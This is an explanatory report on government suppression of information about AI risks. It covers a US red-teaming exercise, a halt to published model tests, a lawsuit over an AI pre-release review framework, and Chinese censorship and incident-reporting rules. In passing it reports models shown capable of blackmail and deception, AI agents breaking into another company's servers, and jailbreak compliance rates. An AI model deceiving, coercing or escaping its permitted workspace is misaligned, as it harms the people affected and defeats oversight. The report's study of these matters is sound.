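# State suppression of information about AI risks, and its effect on safety research and incident reporting

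## What governments can withhold about AI failures, and who needs the information

State suppression of information about AI risks is the use of government power to keep knowledge of an AI system's failures or dangers from people who could act on it. The definition applies whether a ministry wants to avoid embarrassment, protect a favoured industry, or deny a weapon to an enemy. In each case, people who might have repaired the system or stopped using it don't learn about the problem. Both democracies and dictatorships can suppress information in this way.

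Incident reporting, the practice of collecting accounts of what went wrong so that it does not happen again, is routine in aviation, medicine and nuclear power but has barely begun for AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found that only two jurisdictions, China and the European Union, had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI (systems such as chatbots that serve many uses) by July 2025. A government that wants to keep an AI failure quiet therefore often has few reporting systems to dismantle.

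### What there is to know

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, or did something its operators had not authorised. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States took down Tessa, a chatbot for healthy-eating tips, after it reportedly gave advice that could hurt users seeking help. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) lists it among thirteen incidents that volunteers logged in two months.

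A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, as when a driver-assistance system steers towards a barrier and the driver grabs the wheel in time. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has, such as a prompt that gets a chatbot to ignore its safety rules (a "jailbreak"). A test result is what an evaluator finds by deliberately probing a system, often before its release. For example, Wei and Heim mention research from 2025 showing that general-purpose models are capable of blackmail and deception.

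Under the official definition of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies, an event is an AI incident only if it leads to actual harm. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, list the harms as injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of the laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms is a "hazard". Wei and Heim, by contrast, count near misses as incidents.

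How a government defines an AI incident affects how much it can leave unreported. If an AI agent breaks out of its permitted workspace without damaging anything, that is an incident under a definition that includes near misses, but probably only a hazard under the OECD's. A government that counts only events that caused harm can publish an honest list, complete by its own definition, that omits most of what engineers would learn from. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1% did major harm. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 for every harmful event. It is not yet known whether AI incidents follow similar proportions.

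### Who uses it

Developers need full technical details of vulnerabilities and near misses because they are usually the only people who can change the model. They also tend to hear about problems before officials do. In a European Commission poll, consumers with a faulty product had told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. So a state gets most of this information by compelling others to report it or by testing systems itself.

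Outside researchers look for patterns that no single company can see, such as the same failure in rival products. Their safety research is independent only if neither the developer nor the government can silence them. They currently rely heavily on the press. According to Dixon and Frase, the two databases that in 2024 tried to capture all publicly known AI harms both relied on media reports submitted by the public. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor also draws its cases from news outlets. If a censor removes a story, it is likely to disappear from the research record too, and the databases don't show that anything is missing.

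Regulators need enough information to order a recall or write a rule, and reporting to them can change firms' behaviour even without a recall. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study which found that laws requiring firms to report cybersecurity breaches to US state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly because the prospect of reporting deterred careless practice. Test results are also useful to regulators because they are available before harm occurs, when a government can still delay or restrict a release.

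Users need much less detail and need it sooner. For example, a driver needs to know that the software misreads parked lorries, but does not need to know why.

Other states need the information because the same models run in many countries. Perset and colleagues argue for a common reporting format for this reason, since a country that can read about a failure abroad can prevent the same one at home. Even enemies have seen the value of sharing safety technology. During the Cold War, US scientists shared with the Soviet Union technology for preventing the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

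### How a state keeps it back

Censoring news and social media posts limits what the public learns about AI failures, which in turn affects everyone who depends on the press. Even partial censorship can be effective, because nobody can cite a report that disappears after a day, even if a few thousand people remember it.

Classification restricts what insiders can share. When an official marks a test result secret, anyone who passes it on risks dismissal or prosecution, and researchers without a security clearance cannot lawfully obtain it. Even if the people who know of the danger are the best qualified in the country, they may be unable to warn colleagues who lack clearance.

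A duty to report AI incidents to the state looks like openness and is often a step towards it, but it doesn't by itself make the information available to the public, outside researchers or other countries. Mandatory systems usually send reports to a government agency, and what the agency releases afterwards is a separate decision. If it releases nothing, only the agency learns from the incidents. A confidential system can still inform a whole industry. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975, removes the names and regularly sends hazard warnings to people in aviation.

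A government can deter many people from reporting AI failures by pressuring or punishing a few who do. Fear of identification and reprisal is a main reason people do not report, according to the research that Wei and Heim review, and it persists even when reports are anonymous.

A government that pays for research can end a grant or attach conditions to it, such as the right to approve papers before publication. Suppression through funding is hard to document from outside, because a study that loses its funding in the first month has produced no findings, and governments cut budgets for many ordinary reasons.

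Lastly, a government can collect no data at all. Wei and Heim note that regulators sometimes have an incentive not to ask for incident reports, which may make them look bad. Failing to collect data is suppression only if someone chose it. Repealing a reporting duty, or telling an agency to stop asking, is a use of state power. Never having set up a reporting system may just be slowness, and the lack of a general US reporting mandate in mid-2025 is not by itself evidence of suppression.

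### Company secrets and justified secrets

Companies also hide failures without the state's help. Wei and Heim describe a case in which car makers under investigation by the US road-safety regulator denied defects and answered requests with confusing language. One later recalled its cars for the fault it had disputed. AI firms have not agreed on what they should disclose about their models, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, found "systemic opacity" in key areas. Its proposed remedies include whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and a system for reporting harms after release.

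Concealment and suppression differ in whose power keeps the information from the public. A company can stay silent and bind its own staff with contracts, but it has no authority over a rival laboratory or a foreign newspaper's local bureau. A state can silence all of them, and it can also force the company to talk. A firm that says nothing about a failure because no law requires disclosure is concealing it, but if a ministry orders that silence, it is suppression, even though the public sees no difference. The distinction is less clear when officials know of a company's failure and choose not to disclose it, and then it depends on what they knew and what they could have published.

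Confidentiality is justified when a government withholds only the details whose release would itself cause harm, and discloses the finding and its importance. Suppose a government laboratory discovers that a chatbot can guide an untrained person through a dangerous step in making a pathogen. It announces the finding and how often the chatbot succeeded, but withholds the prompts and the laboratory protocol. This is justified because the prompts and protocol are the harmful details, and the people deciding whether to release, buy or restrict the model still have most of the information they need.

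Withholding the method behind a finding is harder to justify than it seems, because outsiders cannot check the finding without it. A laboratory that wanted to exaggerate or play down a danger could use the same rule to avoid scrutiny. The developer also cannot repair the model without the prompts. Both problems shrink if the laboratory shares the method in confidence with the developer and with evaluators who remain free to say publicly whether the result holds up. The model's name is the hardest detail to handle, since users need it to avoid the model but attackers could use it to find their target. Withholding the name until the developer has a fix would resolve many such cases, but not those where no fix exists, and keeping it secret for long enough becomes suppression by default.

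### The claim that hiding failures makes accidents worse

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, then at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the best-known argument that suppressing information itself makes AI more dangerous. Their 2023 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, argues that the danger of AI accidents is most severe in China. The general form of the argument is that states that hide failures learn less from them and have worse accidents.

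Drexel and Kelley start from the premise that societies learn from disasters when people hear about them. After a train carrying chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023, state legislators began work on new safety rules. In China, they argue, the state suppresses such news, and the result is "disaster amnesia," in which the public cannot demand change and nothing forces the government to learn. But by their own account, reform was limited even after the toxic toothpaste of 2007, the poisoned infant formula of 2008 and the Wenzhou high-speed train collision of 2011 became public scandals. They reply that the exposure did not last. That may be right, but then publicity is at most necessary for learning, and something else has to keep up the pressure.

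Drexel and Kelley further argue that this amnesia makes people more optimistic, which leads them to take more risks. An Ipsos survey published in 2022 found that nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. The link between amnesia and optimism is the weakest part of the argument, because Drexel and Kelley themselves observe that China's rise from poverty was closely tied to new technology, which could produce the same optimism in a country with a free press.

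A separate argument concerns officials within the government, who hide bad news from their superiors when they fear for their posts. A small failure then grows because those with the power to stop it don't know about it. During the Great Leap Forward, officials covered up early signs of trouble, and a bad harvest became a famine that killed an estimated 30 million people. In the 1990s, local officials suppressed evidence that the blood trade was spreading HIV. At least a million people caught the virus, and many of the officials were promoted. In *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, which Joe Webster published in his newsletter later in 2023, Kelley added that potential whistleblowers are likely to keep quiet if they expect a heavy backlash and little effect. This argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on the survey or any theory of national mood.

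The argument needs two more premises to apply to AI. The first is that a challenger that wants to overtake a leader will accept more risk. The second is that AI failures will follow the pattern of famines and epidemics. The essay supports this second premise only by analogy because, as its authors conceded, China's AI drive had "not yet produced any crises". The historical cases are also a biased sample, since they are all cover-ups that ended in catastrophe and would leave out any failure that a state hid without further consequence.

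Drexel and Kelley anticipate the objection that China regulates AI more readily than the United States does, and answer that much of this regulation exists to keep companies obedient and suppress information that threatens the regime. Drexel has continued to make this argument. CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), which he wrote with Caleb Withers, lists censorship of information on accidents among three reasons to expect AI catastrophes from China, and CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) says the country's safety culture is probably the greatest source of risk, despite its regulations. The view that China is unconcerned about AI safety has become dated, however. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described a significant shift over two years in how China's AI sector discusses safety, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found the country discussing catastrophic risk more concretely. *Safety Co-Option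 and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects to how others use the argument, citing Drexel and Kelley's 2023 essay among claims of an AI arms race that serve to justify discarding established safety thresholds.

If ignorance of past failures makes the next one worse, it should do so in democracies as well as one-party states, for example when the US government classifies information about a failure. The claim also has two parts, and one can be true without the other. A government might hide a failure from the public and still learn from it internally, or it might respond badly to an accident in progress and draw the right lessons ten years later.

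### The claim that disclosure arms attackers

Others argue that open disclosure also does harm, because some true information is dangerous to spread (an "information hazard"). Criminals can exploit a published vulnerability, and a rival state may learn from a published test result what a model can do or where a military system fails. Wei and Heim partly agree. They write that sharing the details of security vulnerabilities carries risks, but that sharing information about safety hazards is critical to learning. They add that AI safety failures are probabilistic and harder to fix at the level of the model than an ordinary security hole is to patch. Where that is true of an exploitable flaw, the usual compromise in software, which is to withhold the details until a fix is ready and then publish them, is much less useful.

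The two claims can be reconciled, and Drexel and Kelley hold a version of both. They condemn Beijing for concealing its accidents, and they also recommend restricting the flow of easily weaponised AI research to China. One can consistently want accident reports published and instructions for making weapons kept secret. But a single document may contain both, and the official who decides whether to release it may also be the one whom the accident embarrasses.

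If hiding failures is the greater danger, the same fault should recur after a cover-up, among people who could not have known about it, and responses should come late because the warning came late. If disclosure is the greater danger, some attacks should trace back to something a government or researcher published. Evidence that disclosure is the greater danger is harder to find than it might seem, because there is no record of the attacks that secrecy prevented.

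## The United States stops publishing its AI test results, 2024–2026

The US government began testing advanced AI models for dangerous abilities in 2024, and for about a year and a half it published some of what it found. By November 2026, its main testing unit had stopped publishing results, and four federal agencies were fighting a lawsuit to obtain the government's rules for reviewing new models. The country has a free press, independent courts and a law that lets anyone request government records, so keeping such information secret is probably about as hard there as anywhere.

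### A finished report that NIST did not publish

In October 2024, a few dozen researchers at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, spent two days red-teaming AI products, which means attacking them on purpose to find out how they fail. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards, ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises such tests. The targets included Llama, a language model that Meta lets anyone download, and Synthesia's software for making video avatars. According to *Inside the US Government's Unpublished Report on AI Safety*, Will Knight's August 2025 *Wired* article about the exercise, the teams found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, for example by producing misinformation or leaking personal data.

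The exercise also tested NIST's own guidance. Participants sorted the failures using the agency's risk framework for generative AI, and the report on the exercise concluded that some of the framework's categories were too vague to be useful. Companies that checked their products against the same framework could have acted on that conclusion, and publishing it would not have helped attackers. Publishing the 139 attacks would carry more risk, because some of them may still work. But NIST could have published the number of attacks, the kinds of failure and the criticism of its framework without revealing the methods.

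NIST finished the report towards the end of President Biden's term but had still not published it when Knight's article came out, ten months after the exercise. Anonymous sources told him that it was one of several AI documents NIST held back for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration. One of them, who had worked at NIST, added that getting any paper out had become very difficult even under Biden, which suggests that the problem began before the election. A change of government also delays much ordinary work. Neither NIST nor the Commerce Department answered the magazine's questions, so there is no official explanation.

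It is plausible that officials feared a clash with the incoming administration. In July 2025 its AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation from its risk framework, and misinformation was among the failures the teams had produced. But the same plan called for the government to bring academics together to test AI systems for weaknesses, much as the Arlington exercise had done. Nobody has produced an order to withhold the report. If officials shelved it because they expected their next superiors to dislike it, that would still be suppression, but the evidence consists of a few anonymous accounts, so the case is suspected rather than documented.

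### CAISI's reports stop

The main government body that tests AI models before their release is part of NIST. It began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) early in President Trump's second term, and became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily give it access to their models.

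The US AI Safety Institute used to publish its test results. In late 2024 it and its British counterpart released their pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In September 2025 the US institute, by then renamed CAISI, published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Firms could use those figures to choose a model, and attackers gained little from them because the jailbreak was already in circulation. The evaluation also suited the government because it made a Chinese rival look bad, but the institute had published results for American models in 2024.

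In April 2026 the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign days after he became CAISI's director, which some officials attributed to the administration's feud with the company. In May it told CAISI to take down an announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. In June, the week after Trump signed an executive order on AI security, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented the order. CAISI continued to test models internally. This account comes from Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* story that relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

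Security concerns may explain the halt. Cairncross and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had argued that security should weigh more in model evaluation, at a time when models such as Anthropic's Mythos had become able to carry out cyberattacks. Other officials suspected a contest over authority, and thought the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. Both explanations may be true. A White House spokeswoman told the reporters that Cairncross was doing excellent work and that the whole administration was working closely together, without confirming or denying the instruction. Pressure from the companies being tested doesn't explain the halt well, since OpenAI was then asking for a stronger CAISI with more resources. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House, warned that an overzealous testing process could slow deployment, but he objected to the testing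 itself, whoever ran it, rather than to publishing the results.

The halt was supposed to last until agencies had implemented the order. The White House declared a central part of that work complete in early August, but the unit was still not publishing three months later, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. The White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the unit.

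By then CAISSI had no permanent leader. The April director's replacement had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will politicise the findings, or lead officials to tone them down to please the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the unit more attention and money. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of that of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. But more money would not make CAISSI more useful to outside researchers if it cannot publish its results. The British institute still publishes counts of how often models act without authorisation in its tests.

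The unit has stopped publishing reports, which anyone can confirm by checking for new ones. The account of who gave the instruction, and why, still depends on anonymous sources.

### What Executive Order 14409 set up

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, served as the reason for the halt. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), from the nonprofit's later lawsuit seeking the rules made under the order, is a useful guide to how the order works.

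Officials first create a benchmark, a standard set of tests, and use it to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The benchmarking process is classified, and the order does not define the term. A developer with a new model can then ask the government whether the model crosses the threshold. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company can use the model. Selected "trusted partners" may also get access before the general public. Agencies had 60 days to write what the order calls a voluntary framework, which governs the access period and the choice of partners. The order does not classify the framework.

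There is a good argument for this design. If a new model can find software flaws faster than people can, early access gives defenders time to find and repair them before criminals have the same tool. The order is also mild as written. It explicitly rules out mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, according to *New AI Executive Order*, a guide for developers from the law firm Jenner & Block.

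The scheme's weakness is how few people would see the results. Merve Hickok, writing in Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit news outlet, expected that participating companies would learn how their own models scored but the public would not. Some of a model's developers might not know either if they lacked security clearance, nor would many of the people who defend power grids and other critical services. *Declaration of Justin Hendrix* (Hendrix, 2026), a statement the outlet's editor made for the lawsuit, cites her article among several that tried to describe the scheme from outside.

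Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government restricted access to two AI models without relying on any framework. On 12 June the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, gave Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off foreign nationals everywhere from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It used an export-control power that no one had previously applied to AI model access. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for all users worldwide. The government later let a group of trusted partners, reportedly about a hundred organisations, use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the directive.

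According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no specific details of its national-security concern. Arthur E. Rothrock, who runs Legion LegalTech, a company whose litigation software depends on such models, told the court that the ability reportedly at issue remained available in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (*Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock*, 2026). The public cannot tell whether officials found a real danger. If they did, they did not tell the people who had been using the two models, or publicly tell the makers of other models that might share the fault. Justified confidentiality would have meant announcing what the models could do and withholding only the method.

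The directive also makes it harder to regard submitting a model as voluntary, because a developer that declines now knows that the Commerce Department claims the power to have the model switched off within 90 minutes. In late June, OpenAI agreed to the government's request to limit its forthcoming models to partners the government had vetted.

The order also created GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse to coordinate how companies and agencies find software vulnerabilities with the help of AI, confirm them and fix them. Treasury leads it, in consultation with the National Cyber Director and the departments of War and Homeland Security. The White House launched it on 14 July with a two-page press release, which said the clearinghouse had already begun to take in and rank vulnerabilities but named no participating companies, terms or legal basis.

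GOLD EAGLE appears to rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. Those protections lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025 and were due to expire again on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed them. A senior official told reporters that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". Congress had to consider renewal while the programme's terms were still not public.

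On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was complete and that the administration would not publish it. The official acknowledged that it was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day officials went through it with selected companies. Much of its outline leaked at once, and *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (Florence, El-Mallawany and colleagues, 2026), the legal brief in the lawsuit, collects what Axios reported. The framework covers closed models with advanced abilities that could threaten national security, but does not clearly define "closed" or "advanced". It leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. During the 30 days, the developer's own employees have restricted access to the model, which is kept in a high-security environment that logs every use. Officials from several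 parts of the administration share the review.

### The lawsuit for the rules

Protect Democracy, the nonprofit behind the lawsuit, works against what it sees as a drift towards authoritarian government in the United States. On 7 August it filed Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requests with Cairncross's office, the White House science office, the Treasury and the export-control bureau. The act entitles anyone to government records unless one of a short list of exemptions applies. *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (2026) lists the six items that El-Mallawany requested as the group's counsel: the framework's full text, the companies in it or invited to join, its legal authority, and the terms, companies and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE. In its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), Protect Democracy also asked the agencies to release any parts of documents that could be separated from secret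 material, and to justify whatever they withheld. The group did not ask for the classified benchmark or its thresholds.

The law gives an agency ten days to decide whether to treat a request as urgent. On the tenth day Cairncross's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The science office answered that it could not accept requests as attachments and asked El-Mallawany to paste hers into an email. She had heard nothing from the other two when the group sued on 1 September. In its motion, Protect Democracy (2026), the group asked the judge to order searches by 15 September and the release of the records, or reasons for withholding them, by the end of that month.

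In September the two sides reached an agreement, but at the end of October the administration declined to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Protect Democracy posted the government's letter and index of 30 October, which give the details, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a post on a small blog, describes them. The group had narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms that GOLD EAGLE gives to AI companies, the documents naming trusted partners, and the legal authority for both schemes. The agencies found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld all of them in full.

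| Records withheld | Pages | Dates (2026) | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 messages, nearly all emails, telling AI labs which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

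The contents of the records are unavailable, but the messages begin five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were already choosing who could use powerful models before they had finished the rules for doing so. The index has no entry for GOLD EAGLE's terms, which the group had requested. Either the agencies did not find the terms or no such document exists.

Exemption 1 protects information that officials have properly classified to protect national defence or foreign policy. The government invoked it for the framework and the messages about partners, saying that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This is hard to reconcile with what the White House official told reporters in August. Perhaps the official was wrong, someone classified the framework later, or the exemption does not apply. A judge could find out by asking who classified the document and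 when, though American judges usually defer to officials about what would harm national security.

Exemption 3 lets agencies withhold what another statute protects, and the government cites the 2015 act that GOLD EAGLE also appears to rely on. That act protects the secrecy of threat information that companies share with the government. It could easily cover a company's report of a software flaw, but it's much harder to see how it would apply to seven pages of procedure that the government wrote itself.

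Exemption 4, which covers confidential business information, has a firmer basis, because the government says the trusted partners' names came from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence. Exemption 5 protects legal advice, presidential communications, and the drafts and arguments that precede a decision. It fits a draft order from nine days before Trump signed the final version better than it fits a finished framework, though the protection for presidential communications can cover more than the protection for drafts. The government also cites the draft order as its only record of the legal authority for both schemes, and because it claims the draft is privileged, the public has not been told what law allows them.

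In the documents it had reviewed by 6 November, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling that accepted or rejected the exemptions the government claims. In March the same Office of the National Cyber Director had proposed its first rules for handling such requests. *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act* (2026) affirmed the office's commitment to "the fullest possible disclosure".

### What the secrecy costs evaluators and reporters

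Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) lists six people who gave sworn statements in support of the lawsuit: El-Mallawany herself, a news editor, a California state senator, two investors and Rothrock. None of them is a professional outside evaluator of AI models, which leaves a gap in the evidence about the people whose work the lawsuit claims to protect.

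In July, AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, and outside evaluators tried to understand how. Protect Democracy's complaint alleges that these evaluators could not know whether the government's review tests for this kind of failure, or whether GOLD EAGLE takes in reports of it. It also alleges that companies working on repairs could not know whether their fixes would match, duplicate or conflict with federal requirements. The argument is sound, because an evaluator with a small budget would want to spend it on testing what nobody else has tested. But the complaint names no test that went undone, and it also shows that outside research continued. OpenAI invited in two independent groups, which allowed them to publish a long analysis within about six weeks of the break-in.

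The closest view to an evaluator's comes from Griff Bohm, whose firm, Juniper Ventures, invests in companies that measure and certify the safety of AI systems. Florence and colleagues quote him as saying that such companies would organise their work around the federal framework if they could read it. A company that guesses at the specification when building a testing product may have to rework the product when the real one comes out. Bohm has a financial interest in knowing the rules, but he told the court that submitting models for review before release was a good idea.

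The effects on reporters are better documented, because Hendrix could describe his own newsroom's experience. His outlet had covered secret government programmes before, but never an unclassified set of rules that a few private companies could read and the press could not. Its reporters have to rely on anonymous sources, inference and officials' descriptions of documents the reporters have not seen. They cannot check officials' claims about the framework against its text, or tell readers which companies are in the scheme. Hendrix also wanted to investigate whether access had gone to friends and benefactors of the government. He did not claim that it had, but said journalists had no way to find out.

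A reporter's sources also run risks, because the people who know the framework work for companies that expect them to keep it confidential. Some evidently described it anyway, given how quickly its outline reached the press. But such leaks reveal a scheme's main features and seldom its exact wording, which lawyers and evaluators need. Details that the press cannot establish are likely to be missing from the incident databases too.

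Businesses and legislators say they have to make decisions without knowing the rules. On 12 June Rothrock lost access to Fable 5 without notice, in the middle of four projects, and got it back 18 days later. He still does not know whether to spend his small team's time on backup systems in case of another shutdown. All of his company's other software developers work in Canada, and he cannot tell whether the new framework restricts access by nationality as the June directive did. He also requested records in June, and the first agency to answer took 58 days to tell him that it would not treat his request as urgent.

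The state senator, Josh Becker, told the court that California's legislature was about to vote on AI standards covering some of the same dangers as the federal framework, which it could not read. He had in effect been told to avoid conflict with rules he could not see. His complaint is perhaps the most relevant to safety, because a state that doesn't know what the federal government tests may duplicate its work or leave a danger that neither government addresses.

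### Which of these secrets would help an attacker

The White House's public defence is that some aspects of the evaluation need to stay secret and that tests related to national security could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*. This is true of only some of the material.

There are good reasons to keep the classified benchmark secret. A test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon can show attackers what to try. A developer that knew the exact tasks could also train its model to do well or badly on them, and the score would then mean little. But Jake Taylor, a former director of CAISI, argued in Tech Policy Press in August against keeping the whole system closed. He said the government should build public, standardised testing tools, and that the value of trusted, independent standards outweighs the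 risk of revealing something to adversaries. As a compromise, the government could publish the method and sample tasks and keep the live questions secret.

Whether to publish the names of the trusted partners is a closer call than the plaintiffs suggest. A list of a hundred organisations that have an unreleased model capable of cyberattacks would be very useful to anyone who wanted to steal it, because some of them surely guard it less well than its developer does. The number of partners, the criteria for choosing them and an explanation of how excluded companies can apply would not help a thief in the same way. Congress can fairly ask whether the partners include foreign governments, and that can be answered without naming any company. Rothrock points out that outsiders cannot tell a neutral security judgement from a favour to a friend.

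The security case for withholding the framework itself is weak. Officials could redact the details that could help an intruder, such as where a reviewed model is stored and how the government guards it. The agencies maintain that no part of the seven pages can be released separately, but this is hard to believe of the exclusion of open models, for example, which the press has already reported. The government has also shown the rules to the AI developers, who are best placed to game them. A foreign intelligence service might learn from the text which AI abilities most worry the US government, though it would not learn much if the definitions are as loose as the leaks suggest.

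GOLD EAGLE needs to keep unpatched vulnerabilities secret because attackers could exploit them. That reason does not apply to its membership terms, and disclosing the legal authority for either scheme would not help an attacker. There may be legitimate reasons to keep a lawyer's advice private, but they concern candour inside government, not public safety.

Protect Democracy did not ask for the test results, so they are not part of this dispute. If a judge ordered the release of all 60 pages, the public would learn more about how the government reviews models, but not what its testers had found. CAISI's earlier reports show that it can publish results with little harm if it gives the model, the ability tested, the success rate and a comparison, but leaves out the prompts. If even the finding might point attackers to a flaw, officials could hold the report until the developer had a fix. No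 official has announced such a rule for CAISI's reports, and five months after the halt the unit was still not publishing any.

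## AI safety research and incident information in China

Since November 2025, China has required companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the state within four hours. Chinese researchers regularly publish on the dangers of advanced AI, and official bodies have warned the public about AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). But the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees the reporting system, also directs internet censorship, and the reporting rules do not require it to publish anything. The state is therefore well placed to hide an AI failure, though outside of car crashes nobody has yet shown that it has done so.

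### How censors handle sudden accidents

Chinese leaders have long made it a priority to control what the public hears about accidents, attacks and outbreaks of unrest, which officials call "sudden-breaking incidents". According to China Media Project, a research group that studies the Chinese media, the Central Propaganda Department used to direct the coverage. Over the past decade most of that work has moved to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which answers to the department. In 2025 a government emergency plan also gave the CAC the job of coordinating the response to cybersecurity and "information security" emergencies. If a widely used AI system failed badly, the CAC would probably handle both the failure and the news about it.

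In August 2025, residents of Jiangyou, a city in Sichuan, protested against the official response to a filmed case of teenage bullying, and police beat protesters and hauled them away. Videos and comments quickly disappeared from social media, and by 5 August the microblogging site Weibo was blocking searches about the incident. When China Media Project asked Chinese chatbots about the Jiangyou police, two immediately refused to answer. DeepSeek's chatbot began an answer about protests, which then disappeared. Baidu's returned what looked like a prepared notice saying that the claim of police beatings was inaccurate.

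Chatbots can keep up with new censorship because the CAC requires developers to update a list of "unsafe" keywords at least once a week. Developers must submit the list, with at least 10,000 keywords, when they file a model for the agency's approval, which they must do before offering it to the public. They could add the name of a failed AI product as easily as the name of a city. The filters don't catch everything, however. Some chatbots answered questions about Jiangyou when the question used a similar-sounding word that means "soy sauce", and Moonshot's Kimi described an attack outside a primary school using articles that had since disappeared from WeChat.

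The legal grounds for deletion are broad. The *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), in a translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, bans using networks to endanger the nation's "security, reputation, or interests" or to spread false information that disrupts economic or social order. Platforms must delete prohibited material, keep a record of it and report it to the authorities. Officials can have prohibited material from abroad blocked. Early reports of AI failures are often partly wrong, and a censor could treat the errors as grounds for removing an entire report.

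### No confirmed case of a suppressed AI incident

AI systems carried out censorship in the Jiangyou case, but the case didn't involve an AI failure. Apart from those about car crashes, no leaked directives or confirmed deletions on the public record concern an AI failure in China.

This absence is stronger evidence against incidents that would probably have left a trace even if they were suppressed. If censors hid a public disaster, such as an AI error that cut off a city's electricity, thousands of people would have noticed, and there might be a four-in-five chance that a deleted post or a leaked order would reach researchers abroad. Finding no trace would then reduce the odds that such a disaster had happened by 80%. If an AI agent escaped its controls in a company's data centre and only a dozen engineers knew, the chance of a trace might be one in twenty, and finding none would reduce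 the odds by only 5%.

These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that the absence is fairly good evidence against a large, visible AI disaster and almost no evidence about failures inside companies. Most of the near misses that engineers would want to study probably happen inside companies. A short list of Chinese cases in the public incident databases would also be weak evidence, since those databases depend on the press.

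A failure inside a company may also stay secret without state suppression if officials never learn of it. The new reporting rules make officials more likely to learn of such failures.

### The duty to report

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued national rules on cybersecurity incident reporting on 11 September 2025, which took effect on 1 November. They apply to anyone who owns or manages a network in China or provides services through one, including any company that runs a chatbot there. The reporting deadlines appear in China Law Library's English translation, *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, and in Huanqiu's *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问* (2025), an interview with a CAC official on a state-run news site.

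| Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Next step for the gravest incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and finance | The department that protects that infrastructure, and the police | 1 hour | Department tells the CAC and the national police ministry within 30 minutes |
| Central party and state bodies and their affiliates | Their own department's cyberspace office | 2 hours | Office tells the CAC within 1 hour |
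| All other network operators | The provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours | Office tells the CAC within 1 hour |

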